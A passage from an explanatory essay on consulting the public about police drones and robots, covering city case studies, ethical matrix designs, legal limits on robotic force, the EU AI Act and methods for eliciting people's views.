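The St. Louis police department approved a first-responder drone programme in May 2026, then spent six months reviewing other cities' policies and gathering input from neighbourhood groups. The policy that followed forbids arming the drones or using them for routine surveillance, and the police cannot add facial recognition without adopting a new policy. The drones may not interfere with lawful protests but may watch them for a "legitimate public-safety purpose", according to KBIA's *St. Louis police first responder drones expected to fly by Friday*.

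The available reports do not describe what the neighbourhood groups asked for, so it is unclear whether these limits came from them. The police could just as easily have copied the limits from the other cities' policies, since several Californian departments already ban general surveillance. A published list of comments and replies, like San Francisco's, would help to show where the limits came from. The neighbourhoods gave their views after the department had approved the programme, so they could influence how the drones would fly but probably not whether the city should have them.

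Mayor Cara Spencer and the press received the draft policy at the same time, on a Monday, and the city's police board approved it 4–1 that Wednesday, 4 November. Spencer cast the only vote against, citing privacy, public participation and the short time for review, according to STL.News' *St. Louis Police Drone Responds to First 911 Call* (2026). The governor appoints the other four members.

A few hours later the police sent a drone to look for someone who had reportedly been knocking on doors and walking through alleys. The operators found nobody, the caller said the person had left, and the police called off the officers who were on their way. If the drone had arrived a few minutes earlier, its operators might have had to decide whether to follow a person who was walking away and had perhaps done nothing wrong. A ban on "routine surveillance" would not have helped them decide, because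 they were answering a call.

### Discussion tables in the Netherlands and an ethics board at Axon

The Dutch national police took an approach closer to what an ethical matrix needs by seeking citizens' views for an ethical framework on drone use. They planned to give every regional unit a drone and let each unit decide when to use it, guided by the framework. Between January and April 2022, Waag, a Dutch research organisation, and Het Nieuwe Trivium, a group of philosophical practitioners, held discussions with citizens. The organisers used concrete examples of drone flights to find out what participants thought, what would change their minds and which values lay behind their opinions.

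A participant at such a table can explain why she accepts a drone over a car crash but not over a demonstration, a distinction that a yes-or-no vote on a contract would not capture. The organisers put the results into an overview of arguments and considerations for officers to take into account. Officers can consider an argument and still reject it, so the project did not by itself forbid anything. Waag does not report how many people took part or which considerations came from them.

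Axon, the company that makes Tasers, also consulted an ethics board of outside experts on artificial intelligence in policing. In 2022 the board voted 8–4 against even a limited police trial of Taser-armed drones. Weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for use in schools. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project, apparently because of the resignations and the criticism around them. The pause is weaker than a ban because Axon can end it whenever it likes.

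The table compares the six cases. Only the San Francisco vote of 2022 concerned ground robots.

| Case | Who took part | Stage | What changed | Link to participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2022 | Advocacy groups, the Public Defender and the wider public | Before the first vote and between the two votes | Permission for lethal force became a ban | Probable; supervisors reversed their vote after an outcry |
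| Oakland, 2026 | A small town-hall audience; later a privacy commission | Before the council's vote | No reported limit | None shown |
| San Francisco, 2026 | Residents, the oversight agency and 15 organisations | After the first draft | A bar on general surveillance; a warrant rule for homes and yards | Strong for the first, uncertain for the second |
| St. Louis, 2026 | Neighbourhood groups | After the department approved the programme | Rules against arming drones and routine surveillance | Unknown; other cities' policies are an equally good explanation |
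| Dutch police, 2022 | Citizens at discussion tables | While the police were developing the framework | Considerations for officers, with no fixed limit | Direct in general, but unclear for any single consideration |
| Axon, 2022 | Outside experts | Before and after the announcement | A paused project | Probable, through resignations rather than advice |

### Who attends, and when officials change course

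Attendance has ranged from a few people at Oakland's routine annual meeting to a full room at San Francisco's October hearing. In Pasadena, California, a regular commenter complained that a city commission only gets public input "from a handful of people" and urged it to seek out residents who rarely come to evening meetings, Pasadena Now reports.

A well-attended meeting may not represent the city either. In San Francisco, reporters quoted a privacy campaigner, a former police commissioner, the president of an anti-crime group and a representative of the Council on American-Islamic Relations. The head of the city's Hotel Council also spoke and defended police technology, according to CBS News' *San Francisco Police Commission meets over drone-related privacy issues*. None of those quoted described being followed by a drone. Most people in the room opposed the policy, whereas most voters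 had backed Proposition E. The voters and the speakers were answering different questions, so neither result shows what San Franciscans think a drone should do when someone walks away from it.

Officials sometimes change course after public opposition. Minneapolis's council deadlocked over a police drone expansion in July 2026, according to *Minneapolis Police Drone Expansion Fails in Deadlocked Council Vote* (2026). World Journal's *警用無人機遍布加州天空 隱私危機掀民怨* reports that Minneapolis residents had protested against the drone contract and that campaigners in New Orleans stopped a policy that might have allowed armed police drones. St. Paul's leaders halted their city's drone expansion in September, according to *St. Paul Leaders Halt Expansion of Police Drone Program* (2026).

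In Cleveland, where residents worried about arrests and deportations of protesters, a community commission approved a policy that bans drone surveillance of demonstrations except in narrow circumstances, according to Signal Cleveland's *Cleveland police commission approves updated drone policy*. These examples show that opposition can succeed, but not how often, because hearings that change nothing are less likely to make the news.

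San Diego is a more informative comparison, although its case concerned cameras that read licence plates. A local ordinance requires the city council to review police surveillance technology every year. In June 2026 a majority voted to keep the Flock Safety cameras. In November, after several hours of almost entirely hostile comment, the council voted unanimously to withdraw police authorisation to use them, according to KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026).

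Between the two votes, journalists revealed that police had used the cameras during an internal investigation to track an officer and a domestic-violence victim he was allegedly involved with. Two lawsuits also accused the police of acting on mistaken identifications from the cameras, and in one, a man said officers had shot him. A reporter in KPBS's *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights* called the tracking story "the final nail in the coffin", after months of growing national attention to the company.

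Public comment alone was therefore probably not enough. One councilman said he was withdrawing his support for the cameras because police had used them inappropriately, though the police deny any misuse. The ordinance still mattered because it gave the council an established way to withdraw permission once evidence emerged. The council president brought the review forward from December because of the news. Although the council withdrew permission, the cameras will stay on the streetlights until the city and Flock agree on how to take them down.

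## What should the columns be, and what is fixed before anyone is asked?

An ethical matrix sorts people's concerns into columns, and a concern that fits no column is easy to lose. The organisers could keep Mepham's general principles as the columns, use values specific to policing, or give a column to each way the robot might fail.

### Mepham's principles and Europol's values

Wellbeing, autonomy and fairness apply to every row of the matrix. They come from moral philosophy, so they don't favour whoever bought the robot. They are also vague, so a resident who objects to the robot's camera could reasonably put the objection under any of the three.

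Europol's *Assessing Technologies in Law Enforcement* (2025) offers values closer to police work, which could serve as columns instead. It describes a seven-step method for deciding whether to adopt a technology, or whether to use it in a particular case:

1. Describe the moral problem, including immediate reactions such as "this is unjust".
2. Collect the relevant facts and note what is still uncertain.
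3. List the people affected, with their interests, concerns and expectations.
4. Choose the values that matter most, usually three to five.
5. Think of ways to use the technology that respect those values.
6. Test each option against four questions, then estimate its consequences for everyone affected.
7. Write a short summary.

Europol suggests four values for the fourth step. Transparency means police should be as open as possible and must justify any secrecy. Fairness covers outcomes and procedures. Privacy is freedom from interference, including interference with where people go and whom they associate with. Accountability is the police's moral responsibility to promote and balance the other three values.

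The working group chose these values because they were prominent in reviews of ethics codes and in its own 2021 survey of European police organisations. A survey of people whom police had stopped might have produced a different list. None of the four values directly covers physical safety, so an injured caller has no obvious column. Her injury would count only as a consequence in the sixth step. Europol mentions other values that would cover physical safety, such as beneficence, but does not treat them as central.

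The force should reject or change an option if the answer to any of the four questions in the sixth step is no. Would this use always be appropriate in similar conditions? Would police be acting in people's best interests, and not only using them for other goals? Would the public accept the use if it became generally known? Does the force have the skills and resources to take responsibility for it? Sending the robot after the person who walks away would probably fail the first question, because a rule to follow everyone who leaves would also apply to many witnesses and neighbours.

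The force estimates the short-term and long-term effects on each party of each option that passes, then picks the option with the best total. Mepham's manual warns against adding up effects in this way, but here the force does so only after the questions have ruled out some options.

### Columns for what can go wrong

The mathematician Cathy O'Neil and the philosopher Hanna Gunn adapted the ethical matrix for algorithms in *Near Term Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Matrix* (2023). According to *ECHO*, matrices of this kind still have a row for each group affected, but their columns are problems in the system. One column might be for data that leave some people out, and another for a bad proxy, or stand-in, for something the system cannot measure directly. The cells contain the harm each problem could cause.

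ECHO has five columns, each for a kind of bias. The definitions below are ECHO's, and the police examples are hypothetical.

| Kind of bias | What goes wrong | Example for a police robot |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | The training data leave out part of the population | The software learned to recognise people from footage with hardly any wheelchair users |
| Measurement | The system relies on a poor proxy | It treats walking away as a sign of guilt |
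| Algorithmic | Design choices cause more errors for some groups | A simple model of how people move misjudges anyone with an unusual gait |
| Evaluation | The tests do not resemble real use | Engineers tested the robot only on adult volunteers in daylight |
| Deployment | People use the system in a setting it was not designed for | Software meant to advise an operator starts choosing whom to follow |

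Researchers at the Aristotle University of Thessaloniki tried the method on AI systems for diagnosing disease and for hiring. They used GPT-4, a language model, to suggest stakeholders and kept four for each setting. For hiring, these were the applicant, marginalised groups of applicants, the developer and the company. They then used ChatGPT-4 to draft short scenarios, each putting the reader in one stakeholder's place and describing one kind of bias. Two settings, five biases and four stakeholders gave 40 combinations.

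After a one-hour lecture on bias and harm, 251 students at two European universities read two scenarios each and chose up to two harms per scenario from a list. Most had a background in science or technology, mainly computer science. ChatGPT-4 answered the same questions, and the researchers pooled its answers with the students'. The researchers entered a harm in the cell if at least half of the answers included it. If no harm reached half, they entered the most common one and any others within five percentage points of it.

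The patient's row listed worse health and wellbeing under every kind of bias, which appeared in 47 to 80 per cent of answers, depending on the bias. For patients as a social group, stereotyping was the most common answer under four of the five biases. For job applicants, the most common answer was lost opportunities.

The researchers also tested whether the pattern of harms differed from one bias to another. It clearly differed in only one of the eight pairs of setting and stakeholder, the one for patients as a social group (p = 0.001). Four other pairs met a lenient threshold of p < 0.10, which the researchers chose because the study was exploratory. These results are only weak evidence that people foresee different harms when the column changes, though with about 16 answers per scenario, the study could have missed real differences.

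The participants are another problem. Some chose "technology-facilitated violence" for scenarios that contained no violence. The researchers acknowledge that most had never held the roles they were judging. That would matter even more for a police robot, because students whom police have never stopped may not know what being stopped is like.

Columns of this kind are more useful for deciding what to repair. An engineer who reads "the software treats leaving as a sign of guilt" knows where to start, but "people may lose their freedom to leave" doesn't identify which part of the robot to change.

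### One complaint in three tables

Suppose a man who had only gone to fetch a neighbour complains that the robot followed him for two streets and that nobody would tell him why. Each scheme would record something different about his complaint.

| Columns | Possible entries | Remedy they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Mepham's principles | Wellbeing: the robot frightened him. Autonomy: he could not leave without a machine behind him. Fairness: it follows people on his estate more often than elsewhere | Follow fewer people, or nobody |
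| Europol's values | Privacy: police have a record of his route. Transparency: nobody explained. Accountability: he does not know who made the decision. Fairness: as above | Explain the decision, delete the video and name the officer responsible |
| Kinds of bias | Measurement: the software took his leaving as a sign of guilt | Improve the software |

The third scheme may miss the complaint. *Regulating Police Robots*, a 2023 paper by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari on how American law should treat these machines, distinguishes the risks of a robot that malfunctions from those of one that works as intended. If the operator followed the man because the policy was to follow everyone who leaves, the robot worked as intended. The man would be just as frightened, but a table of biases would have nowhere to record his complaint.

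Europol's values suit a force that has already decided to follow people and wants to do it responsibly. An objection to following people at all also fits under privacy, but several of the remedies these values suggest would leave the policy in place. Mepham's columns centre on the man's freedom to leave, so they suit a consultation about whether the robot should follow anyone.

For the emergency call, it is probably best to keep wellbeing, autonomy and fairness as the columns and use Europol's values as prompts. Asking "would you know whom to complain to?" could produce an entry about fair procedure, which would go under fairness. The engineers can keep a separate table of failures, with a note of which matrix entries each failure would affect.

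### Double counting

An extra column may add no information if it overlaps with another. Privacy, autonomy and dignity overlap, and Europol describes infringements of privacy as a threat to autonomy. If each has its own column, the robot following the man could appear as three objections even though only one thing happened to him.

Suppose, for example, that following gets −2 for the man's autonomy and +2 for the victim's wellbeing, because the video might help to catch her attacker. The total is zero. If the organisers add columns for privacy and dignity and enter −2 in each for the same reason, the total becomes −4, although the robot's behaviour hasn't changed. Supporters of following could likewise raise the total by splitting the victim's wellbeing into safety, justice and peace of mind. Mepham's advice not to add the scores helps, but the number of negative cells may still sway readers.

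Values that overlap can still cover different harms. A drone that films the man from too far away for him to notice invades his privacy but leaves him free to go where he likes. A robot that trails him at two metres with its camera off restricts his freedom of movement without invading his privacy. Announcing over the robot's loudspeaker that he is a suspect would injure his dignity, even if the robot never moved.

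One way to check for double counting is to ask whether a change to the robot would remove one entry but leave the other. Switching off the camera would remove an entry about the recording but not one about the robot behind him, so both should stay. If the same entry, that he cannot leave without a robot following him, appears under both autonomy and dignity, one of the two should be removed.

### Who should choose the columns?

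Mepham's columns came from philosophers, Europol's partly from police organisations and ECHO's from research on bias. None began with the people who would live near a police robot. They might want a column for something the specialists overlooked, such as whether they would still call the police.

ECHO also shows how a technical decision can exclude a concern. Its researchers borrowed a list of harms but removed harms to society as a whole, such as damage to the environment or the reinforcement of institutional inequities, because these are hard to trace to one design decision. Much of Williams and Haring's objection to working with the police belongs in that category, and participants using the shortened list could not have chosen that category.

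Organisers could let people describe their concerns in their own words before showing them any columns. If several concerns don't fit, the matrix probably needs another column. They should then settle the columns before anyone scores the options, because someone who has seen the scores could split or merge columns to favour one option. The police can suggest columns but should not have the final say, since a missing column could hide complaints against them.

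### The law on force

Some questions should not go into the matrix. No number of residents could authorise the robot to follow only people of a particular race. Europol's method assumes that the police force has already settled whether a use is lawful, though people who design such methods admit that law often lags behind technology and leaves grey areas.

For police robots, the most important legal limits concern force. The main international standard is the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials, which a United Nations congress adopted in Havana in 1990. Officers must try non-violent means first and keep any force in proportion to the offence and to their legitimate aim. They may fire at a person only in grave cases, such as an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and may intentionally kill only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect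 life.

American constitutional law is looser. In *Graham v. Connor*, the Supreme Court asked whether force was "objectively reasonable" from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene. An officer who steers a robot from a van several streets away is not on the scene and is in no danger. Isaacs and colleagues point out that many police policies are written for officers who are on the scene and in danger, so police departments would need new rules before they used a robot this way.

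### Can a machine meet the standard?

Peter Asaro, who studies the ethics of robotics at the New School, thinks machines should not use force on their own. In *Hands up, Don't Shoot!* (2016), he calls the question of whether and how to design a robot that might use violence the "deadly design problem". *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?*, a preliminary draft from the same year, sets out the argument in detail. He reads the international standards as requiring force to be discriminate, proportionate, accountable to the public, and necessary to prevent imminent death or grave injury.

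A robot would first have to recognise a threat. Almost any object can be a weapon, but a person leaning on a crutch is not armed. Police have shot people holding toy guns and a deaf man who did not obey spoken orders. The robot would therefore have to work out what someone intends to do from the situation, not just from a movement or an object.

The robot would then have to weigh the threatened harm against the harm of preventing it. Asaro regards this as a value judgement, which an estimate of probabilities cannot replace. In his view, the law requires a human to make that judgement and answer for it. Nobody can hold the robot responsible, and he thinks holding its programmers responsible would be awkward or impossible.

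Self-defence, the usual justification for police shootings, also does not apply to a robot, which can be damaged but not injured. Stanford CIS's *A New York Lawmaker Wants to Ban Police Use of Armed Robots* quotes Asaro's conclusion that "a robot has no right to self-defense". A robot could use force only to protect a person.

Asaro's reading is stricter than the text of the Basic Principles, which require an imminent threat of death or serious injury only for the use of firearms and allow officers to use lesser force for other legitimate aims. He also raised his doubts about machine perception in 2016, and software has since become much better at recognising objects and speech. But better perception does not settle who would be accountable for a mistake, so the argument about accountability is the stronger part of his case.

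The argument is weaker for most police robots, because they have a human operator. According to a commentary published by the Future of Life Institute, remote-controlled lethal force raises ethical problems but no special legal problem, because entering the command to detonate a bomb is like a sniper pulling a trigger.

### Rules for officers, applied to robots

Isaacs and colleagues ask whether lawmakers could simply extend the rules for officers to robots. They distinguish rules that restrict the police, such as the requirement of a warrant to search a home, from rules that give them powers. The restrictions usually make sense for robots too, since an arbitrary search does the same harm whether an officer or a robot carries it out. The powers need more thought, because many exist to protect officers from danger.

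They propose three questions. Do people want robots to do this job at all? Is there a reason to give a robot as much latitude as an officer? Would the harms that existing rules prevent also occur with a robot? American police who lawfully stop someone may sometimes pat down the person's outer clothing for weapons. A robot hardly needs that power, because nobody would be standing within reach of the weapon. But a robot that detained people should still need grounds for suspicion, and it should not hold them longer than an officer could.

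The same questions are useful for the person who walks away. Officers can generally watch and follow people in public, but people may not want a robot to do so. The law therefore leaves much of the choice between following, holding position and withdrawing open to consultation. Isaacs and colleagues would fix one limit in advance by requiring a warrant before police use a robot's data to track someone's movements over time. Compiling a month of a man's journeys would require a warrant under this rule, but following him for two streets might not.

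They would allow no autonomous weapons, and they see a strong case against arming police robots at all. If a jurisdiction allows remote force, they want much stricter standards for it than for force used by officers in person. Operators would have to try hard to defuse the situation, and lawmakers might permit force only where it replaces something more lethal. The weapon would stay locked until a supervisor approved its use, and an independent, public review would follow every use.

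### A moratorium on robotic force

The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, proposes a moratorium. Regulation would forbid police to arm a robot, use one in a way reasonably likely to kill or injure someone, or physically threaten anyone with one. The ban would cover less-lethal weapons such as Tasers, so it would go further than San Francisco's ban on lethal force.

The first of its two reasons is that police in the United States face too little oversight and liability. Isaacs and colleagues give the example of qualified immunity, a doctrine under which an injured person usually cannot recover damages from an officer unless an earlier case with nearly identical facts has already established the right. One court had ruled that police may not release a dog on a suspect who is lying down. When police released a dog on a man sitting with his arms raised, that ruling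 did not help him because the facts were not close enough. Robots will keep producing situations that no court has considered, so their victims may often lose.

The second reason is that researchers know too little about how armed robots affect people. The moratorium could last until a task force had studied the subject, including the views of people in the communities where police would be most likely to use such robots. Residents would then have a say in whether the ban should end, but a workshop about emergency calls could not lift it.

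A separate rule in the same framework would prohibit a robot from intentionally obstructing a person's movement without consent, except to protect that person during a search and rescue or to keep people away from a hazard. The robot in the running example could therefore follow someone without breaking this rule, but it could not block the pavement to stop them leaving.

### Could armed robots save lives?

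Supporters of armed robots think the moratorium would lead to more deaths. An officer who fears for her life may shoot too early, while an operator at a safe distance can wait until he knows whether the object in a man's hand is a gun. Officers facing an armed suspect often cannot use a Taser because they would have to stand too close, but a robot could approach. Joh (2016) also suggests in *Policing Police Robots* that robots could make arrests and searches safer for both suspects and officers. The Basic Principles give this view some support because they encourage governments to develop non-lethal weapons that reduce the need for deadly ones.

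The military analyst Paul Scharre, who takes a position between the two camps, told WSKG (2022) that San Francisco's proposal offered a false choice between killing with a robot and endangering officers, because police could send in a robot with a non-lethal weapon. In 2016, sheriff's deputies in Los Angeles County used an unarmed robot to disarm a barricaded man.

Opponents doubt that the benefits would outweigh the extra force. The EFF, a digital-rights group, expects armed robots to increase excessive force, partly because an officer on the scene generally has better information than a remote operator. The ACLU accepts that remote lethal force can be constitutional, but thinks it would rarely make a decisive difference and leaves a lot of room for overuse. Asaro cites SWAT teams as a precedent. Police created them for bank robberies and armed riots but now use them mainly to serve drug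 warrants.

Nobody can settle this from experience, because American police had killed with a robot only once, in Dallas, when Isaacs and colleagues wrote. The possible benefit is real, especially for less-lethal weapons. But a wrongful killing can't be undone, and a force can lift a moratorium if better evidence appears, which seems a good reason to keep the ban while researchers gather evidence. Isaacs and colleagues also warn that if a ban ever stopped police from saving many people, public anger could lead to hasty deregulation.

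### The EU's AI Act

In Europe, the Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) adds limits. It regulates uses of AI and has no separate category for police robots, so a robot that an officer steers by hand may fall largely outside it. Adding face recognition brings the robot under the Act. Since February 2025, the Act has banned police from identifying people remotely and in real time in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding a kidnapping victim, preventing an imminent threat to life or locating a suspect in a listed serious crime.

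Other police uses are legal but count as high-risk, including some software that assesses how likely someone is to commit a crime. These uses carry extra duties, and public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start. A program that only keeps the robot five metres behind a pedestrian is not clearly high-risk, but one that profiles the pedestrian as a likely offender may well be.

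An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as those in policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. A European force that consults residents in 2026 must already respect the ban on live face identification, but it could deploy a high-risk system before the assessment becomes compulsory. Doing the assessment anyway would be sensible, since the matrix would supply part of the material.

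### The fixed conditions

For the emergency call, the following conditions should be kept outside the matrix. Some are already law in many places. Others are proposals that a police force would have to adopt.

| Condition | Basis |
|---|---|
| The robot carries no weapon, and nobody uses it to injure or threaten a person | Policing Project's proposed moratorium; local bans in some cities |
| It does not block anyone's way, except in a rescue or to keep people from a hazard | Policing Project's proposal |
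| It does not enter a home without a warrant, consent or another legal ground that would cover an officer | Existing search law, which Isaacs and colleagues would extend to robots |
| Police do not use its data to track a person over time without a warrant | Isaacs and colleagues' proposal |
| Nobody selects people for it to follow because of their race or another protected characteristic | Equality law |
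| In the EU, it does not identify faces live in public outside the permitted exceptions | AI Act |
| A named person answers for each deployment | The accountability that Asaro and Europol both require |

Participants can ask for stricter limits than these conditions set, but they cannot trade the conditions away for a benefit in another cell. Otherwise a large enough gain for residents could seem to justify injuring the person who walks away. An option that breaks a condition, such as driving the robot into someone's path, should not appear in the matrix.

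The organisers should show participants the basis for each condition, because a police force could otherwise present its own preferences as legal requirements. For example, a lawyer can check the claim "The law does not let us withdraw from a call." The residents would still decide matters such as when the robot may follow someone, how close it may come, how long the police keep the video, and whether the city should have the robot.

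## How are people's positions elicited, and how far can the answers be trusted?

After choosing the rows, the columns and the non-negotiable conditions, the organisers must find out what the people in each row think the robot should do when someone walks away from it. A public hearing gives them the views of whoever turns up, while four other methods let them choose whom to ask and what to ask about.

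| Method | What participants do | What the organisers get | What they may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey with scenarios | Rate short descriptions or videos | The share of a large group that accepts each use | Reasons and conditions |
| Pairwise choices | Choose between two cases, many times over | An estimate of how much each consideration weighs | Anything the designers left out of the cases |
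| Structured deliberation | Rank options, discuss them, rank them again | Reasons, and any change of mind | The views of people who dislike speaking in a group |
| Design game | Invent conflicts between principles and negotiate over them | Conditions for accepting a second choice | Figures that hold for a whole city |

None of the studies described here asked about a person walking away from a police robot, although two of them come close.

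### Surveys with scenarios

In a scenario survey, researchers describe, film or animate a situation and ask many people the same question about it. If they change one detail and leave the rest alone, they can measure how much that detail affects the answers.

*Citizen Consultation on the Police Use of Artificial Intelligence in the UK* (2025) reports an online survey of 10,114 people aged 14 and over by CENTRIC, a research centre that works with British police forces. The survey covered 32 uses of AI. In one, a robot patrols the respondent's neighbourhood and high-crime areas by itself and contacts the nearest police station if it identifies a potentially critical situation. Acceptance ranged from 27.4 per cent for AI that answers emergency calls to 62.4 per cent for AI that identifies people who sexually exploit children. CENTRIC lists patrol robots among the uses with low acceptance and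 high risk. People might more readily accept the robot in the running example because it goes only where a caller has asked for help, but this would need to be tested by consulting them.

For *A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense*, Cooney, Shiomi and colleagues (2023) surveyed people in Japan and the United States about robots that use force. Participants watched eight-second animations in which someone attacks a victim and a defender steps in. The defender was a human, a humanoid robot or a self-driving car, and the amount of force varied. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable they found the defender's actions. Valid answers came from 299 participants in Japan and 249 in the United States.

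In both countries, ratings were highest when a robot pushed or disarmed an attacker who was using lethal force. They were lowest for the car and for a robot that used lethal force, though only the car's rating in Japan fell below the midpoint of the scale. The Japanese participants preferred a human defender to a robot. The Americans showed no clear preference and were more willing than the Japanese to accept lethal force from a robot.

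Some of that contrast may have little to do with nationality. About 69 per cent of the American participants were men, against 48 per cent of the Japanese, and Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that men tend to favour using force more than women do. They also recruited the Americans through Amazon's marketplace for online tasks and the Japanese through an agency. Police considering an unarmed robot don't need to ask about lethal force, but they would face the same problem if they compared two districts they had surveyed in different ways.

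In *Attitudes Toward AI-powered Robots in Policing*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) used videos of robots to survey 1,194 officers in a Chinese provincial capital. One 30-second video showed a friendly "service" robot comforting a lost girl. The other showed a "crime-fighting" robot that meets a suspicious person in a dark alley, gathers intelligence and uses face recognition. On a scale from 7 to 42, average support was 31.5 for the service robot and 32.0 for the crime-fighting one. Both averages were well above the midpoint of 24.5, so the officers clearly liked both robots. Their preference for the crime-fighting robot was statistically significant but small.

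Officers elsewhere have been less enthusiastic. Fan, Korivand and colleagues (2024) collected open-ended questionnaires from 37 officers and held focus groups with 14 about robots that communicate with the public on behalf of police. Most officers thought the robots could make communication more effective, but they were generally sceptical and had little trust in them. The two studies concerned different robots, so they don't contradict each other. The method may also matter, because officers writing in their own words can raise doubts that a list of statements to agree with might not prompt.

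### Pairwise choices

Most people can say which of two cases they prefer, even though few could say exactly how much a stranger's freedom to leave matters compared with a victim's safety. Researchers therefore show each participant a long series of paired cases and estimate the weights that would explain their choices.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed participants pairs of fictional patients and asked which patient in each pair should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients could differ in how many years of life they would gain, how many elderly dependents they had, how long they had been on the waiting list, how many hours they could work after the transplant and how obese they were.

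The researchers analysed the choices with a Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each feature has a fixed weight for a given person, and that the weighted differences add up to determine how likely she is to choose patient A over patient B:

log(P(A) / P(B)) = β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + …

Here P(A) is the probability that she chooses A, each d is the difference between the two patients on one feature, and each β is the weight she gives that feature.

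Suppose organisers used the same model to compare two policies for the robot. Under policy A, the robot follows ten innocent people a month and helps to find three violent suspects. Under policy B, it follows two innocent people and helps to find one suspect. A resident's earlier choices imply a weight of −0.2 for each innocent person followed and +0.9 for each suspect found. Policy A therefore scores 0.2 higher than policy B (8 × (−0.2) + 2 × 0.9 = 0.2), and the model predicts that she will choose A about 55 per cent of the time. It also implies that she would let the robot follow 4.5 more innocent people for each extra suspect found, a trade-off she has never stated and might find appalling.

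The model can also miss a condition, such as the exception for weapons and injuries that the woman at the public meeting wanted. If both options in a pair concern the same call, the weapon is present in both or in neither, so its difference is zero and it adds nothing to the sum. To capture her exception, the designers would have to add a separate feature for following someone when the caller has reported a weapon. If they don't think to add it, the model will average her answers about armed and unarmed people into a view she does not hold.

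Comparing many pairs is tiring, so some researchers use active learning, in which software picks each new pair based on the participant's earlier answers. This can reduce the number of questions, but *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that its effectiveness depends on the model's assumptions and on how much people's preferences and answers vary. If a participant gives an early answer that they would not repeat, the software may ask the wrong questions afterwards.

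### Structured deliberation

A structured deliberation follows fixed steps so that organisers can compare people's views before and after they talk. Verdiesen and Dignum (2022), in *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment*, tried one on a military case. They invited 33 experts. The 14 who took part came from the Dutch defence ministry, research, policy, industry and a non-governmental organisation, and met online in two panels.

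In the scenario, an autonomous armed aircraft protects soldiers who are clearing bombs from a road, and it detects movement behind a rock. The experts considered six options:

| Option | What the aircraft does |
|---|---|
| A | Recognises weapons aimed at the soldiers and only warns them |
| B | Recognises the weapons and asks permission to attack |
| C | Recognises the weapons and attacks automatically |
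| D | Also identifies the people as enemies by their faces, with 99 per cent confidence, and attacks automatically |
| E | Makes the same identification and asks the commander's permission to attack |
| F | None of the options is acceptable |

Each expert first wrote down an advantage and a disadvantage of every aircraft action and ranked the options. During the session, the experts marked which values each option promoted or threatened, choosing from a list that included safety, accountability and human dignity. They then discussed those values, ranked the options again and compared the results.

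Verdiesen and Dignum combined the rankings with a Borda count, which turns places into points. In the version where the lowest total wins, a first place counts as one point, a second place as two, and so on. If seven people put an option first and five put it second, its total is 17.

Twelve people gave usable answers. Before the discussion, the order from most to least acceptable was A, B, E, C, D, F. Afterwards, only the two automatic attacks, C and D, changed places, so that D, the one with face identification, became the more acceptable. The experts still preferred a warning to any attack, and an attack with permission to an automatic one.

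Most participants said that they had not changed their order, or had not meant to. Verdiesen and Dignum suggest that the discussion may have influenced some of them without their noticing. That is possible, but in a group of 12, one or two people can reverse the order of two options whose totals are close. Some of the movement may also have been chance, since no comparison group ranked the options twice without a discussion.

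The conversation was more informative than the change in ranking. A computer vision specialist thought 99 per cent confidence was too uncertain to rely on, while military participants took the same figure as a sign that the system was more reliable. Officers and residents could disagree in the same way about a police robot that recognises weapons, and a ranking alone would not show that they understood the machine differently.

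Option F came last both times. The participants worked on autonomous weapons or in related fields, and Verdiesen and Dignum acknowledge that non-experts might rank the options differently. Organisers who add "no robot" to a list should therefore not take a low ranking for that option as approval of the robot unless the participants included people who oppose it.

### Design games

Catherine Menon and her colleagues at the University of Hertfordshire designed a workshop game called EETAS (Ethical Trade-offs in Autonomous Systems) about robots that help people at home. Such a robot may have to choose between principles. For example, if its owner asks for an alcoholic drink that could harm him, it cannot both obey him and protect his health. Menon, Carta and colleagues describe the game and a pilot study in *Improving Public Engagement with Ethical Complexities of Assistive Robots*.

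Teams of four to ten people receive a plain description of the robot and a list of principles, such as safety, privacy and obedience. They then invent situations in which two principles conflict. If they get stuck, they can take each principle in turn and ask what would happen if the robot applied it too much, not enough or unequally. A police robot that applied privacy too much might blur every face, so that officers couldn't recognise an attacker. One that applied it unequally might avoid filming through people's windows but film a man sleeping in a doorway.

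In the second phase, teams swap situations and score one another. A team earns one point for each situation its partner team accepts as realistic, two points for agreeing on what the robot should do in a situation, and three more for naming workable constraints under which it would accept something else. For example, a team that wants the police robot to hold its position might accept following if the caller has reported a weapon and the robot stays 20 metres back. A matrix needs conditions like these, which surveys rarely collect.

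The two points for agreement could be a problem in a consultation about policing, because a player who keeps disagreeing loses points for her team, and she may be the only one at the table whom police have ever stopped. Organisers could avoid this by giving the same two points to a team that clearly records its disagreement.

Players also have a block with sliding bars. Each bar represents two competing principles, and players move it to show a compromise between them. In the pilot, teams used the block for 45 per cent of the first phase but hardly used it in the second, when they had to decide what the robot should do. The block may help people notice a conflict more than resolve it, since they can't use a bar to express a condition such as "only if there is a weapon".

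The pilot had fewer than 20 participants, of whom 93 per cent had a background in design. They rated their own understanding of the ethical trade-offs from 0 to 5. The average rose from 2.6 to 3.8 among those without a robotics background and from 3.4 to 4.2 among those with one. Participants felt they had learned something, but the pilot did not test whether they would have reached the same preferences in another team or on another day.

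Menon and colleagues also made a digital version for people who cannot or will not attend a workshop. Each participant works alone, watching short videos of a robot and moving the bars on a screen. Nobody has to speak in front of strangers, but the organisers choose the situations and principles beforehand, so participants can't raise a conflict the organisers missed.

### How the question affects the answer

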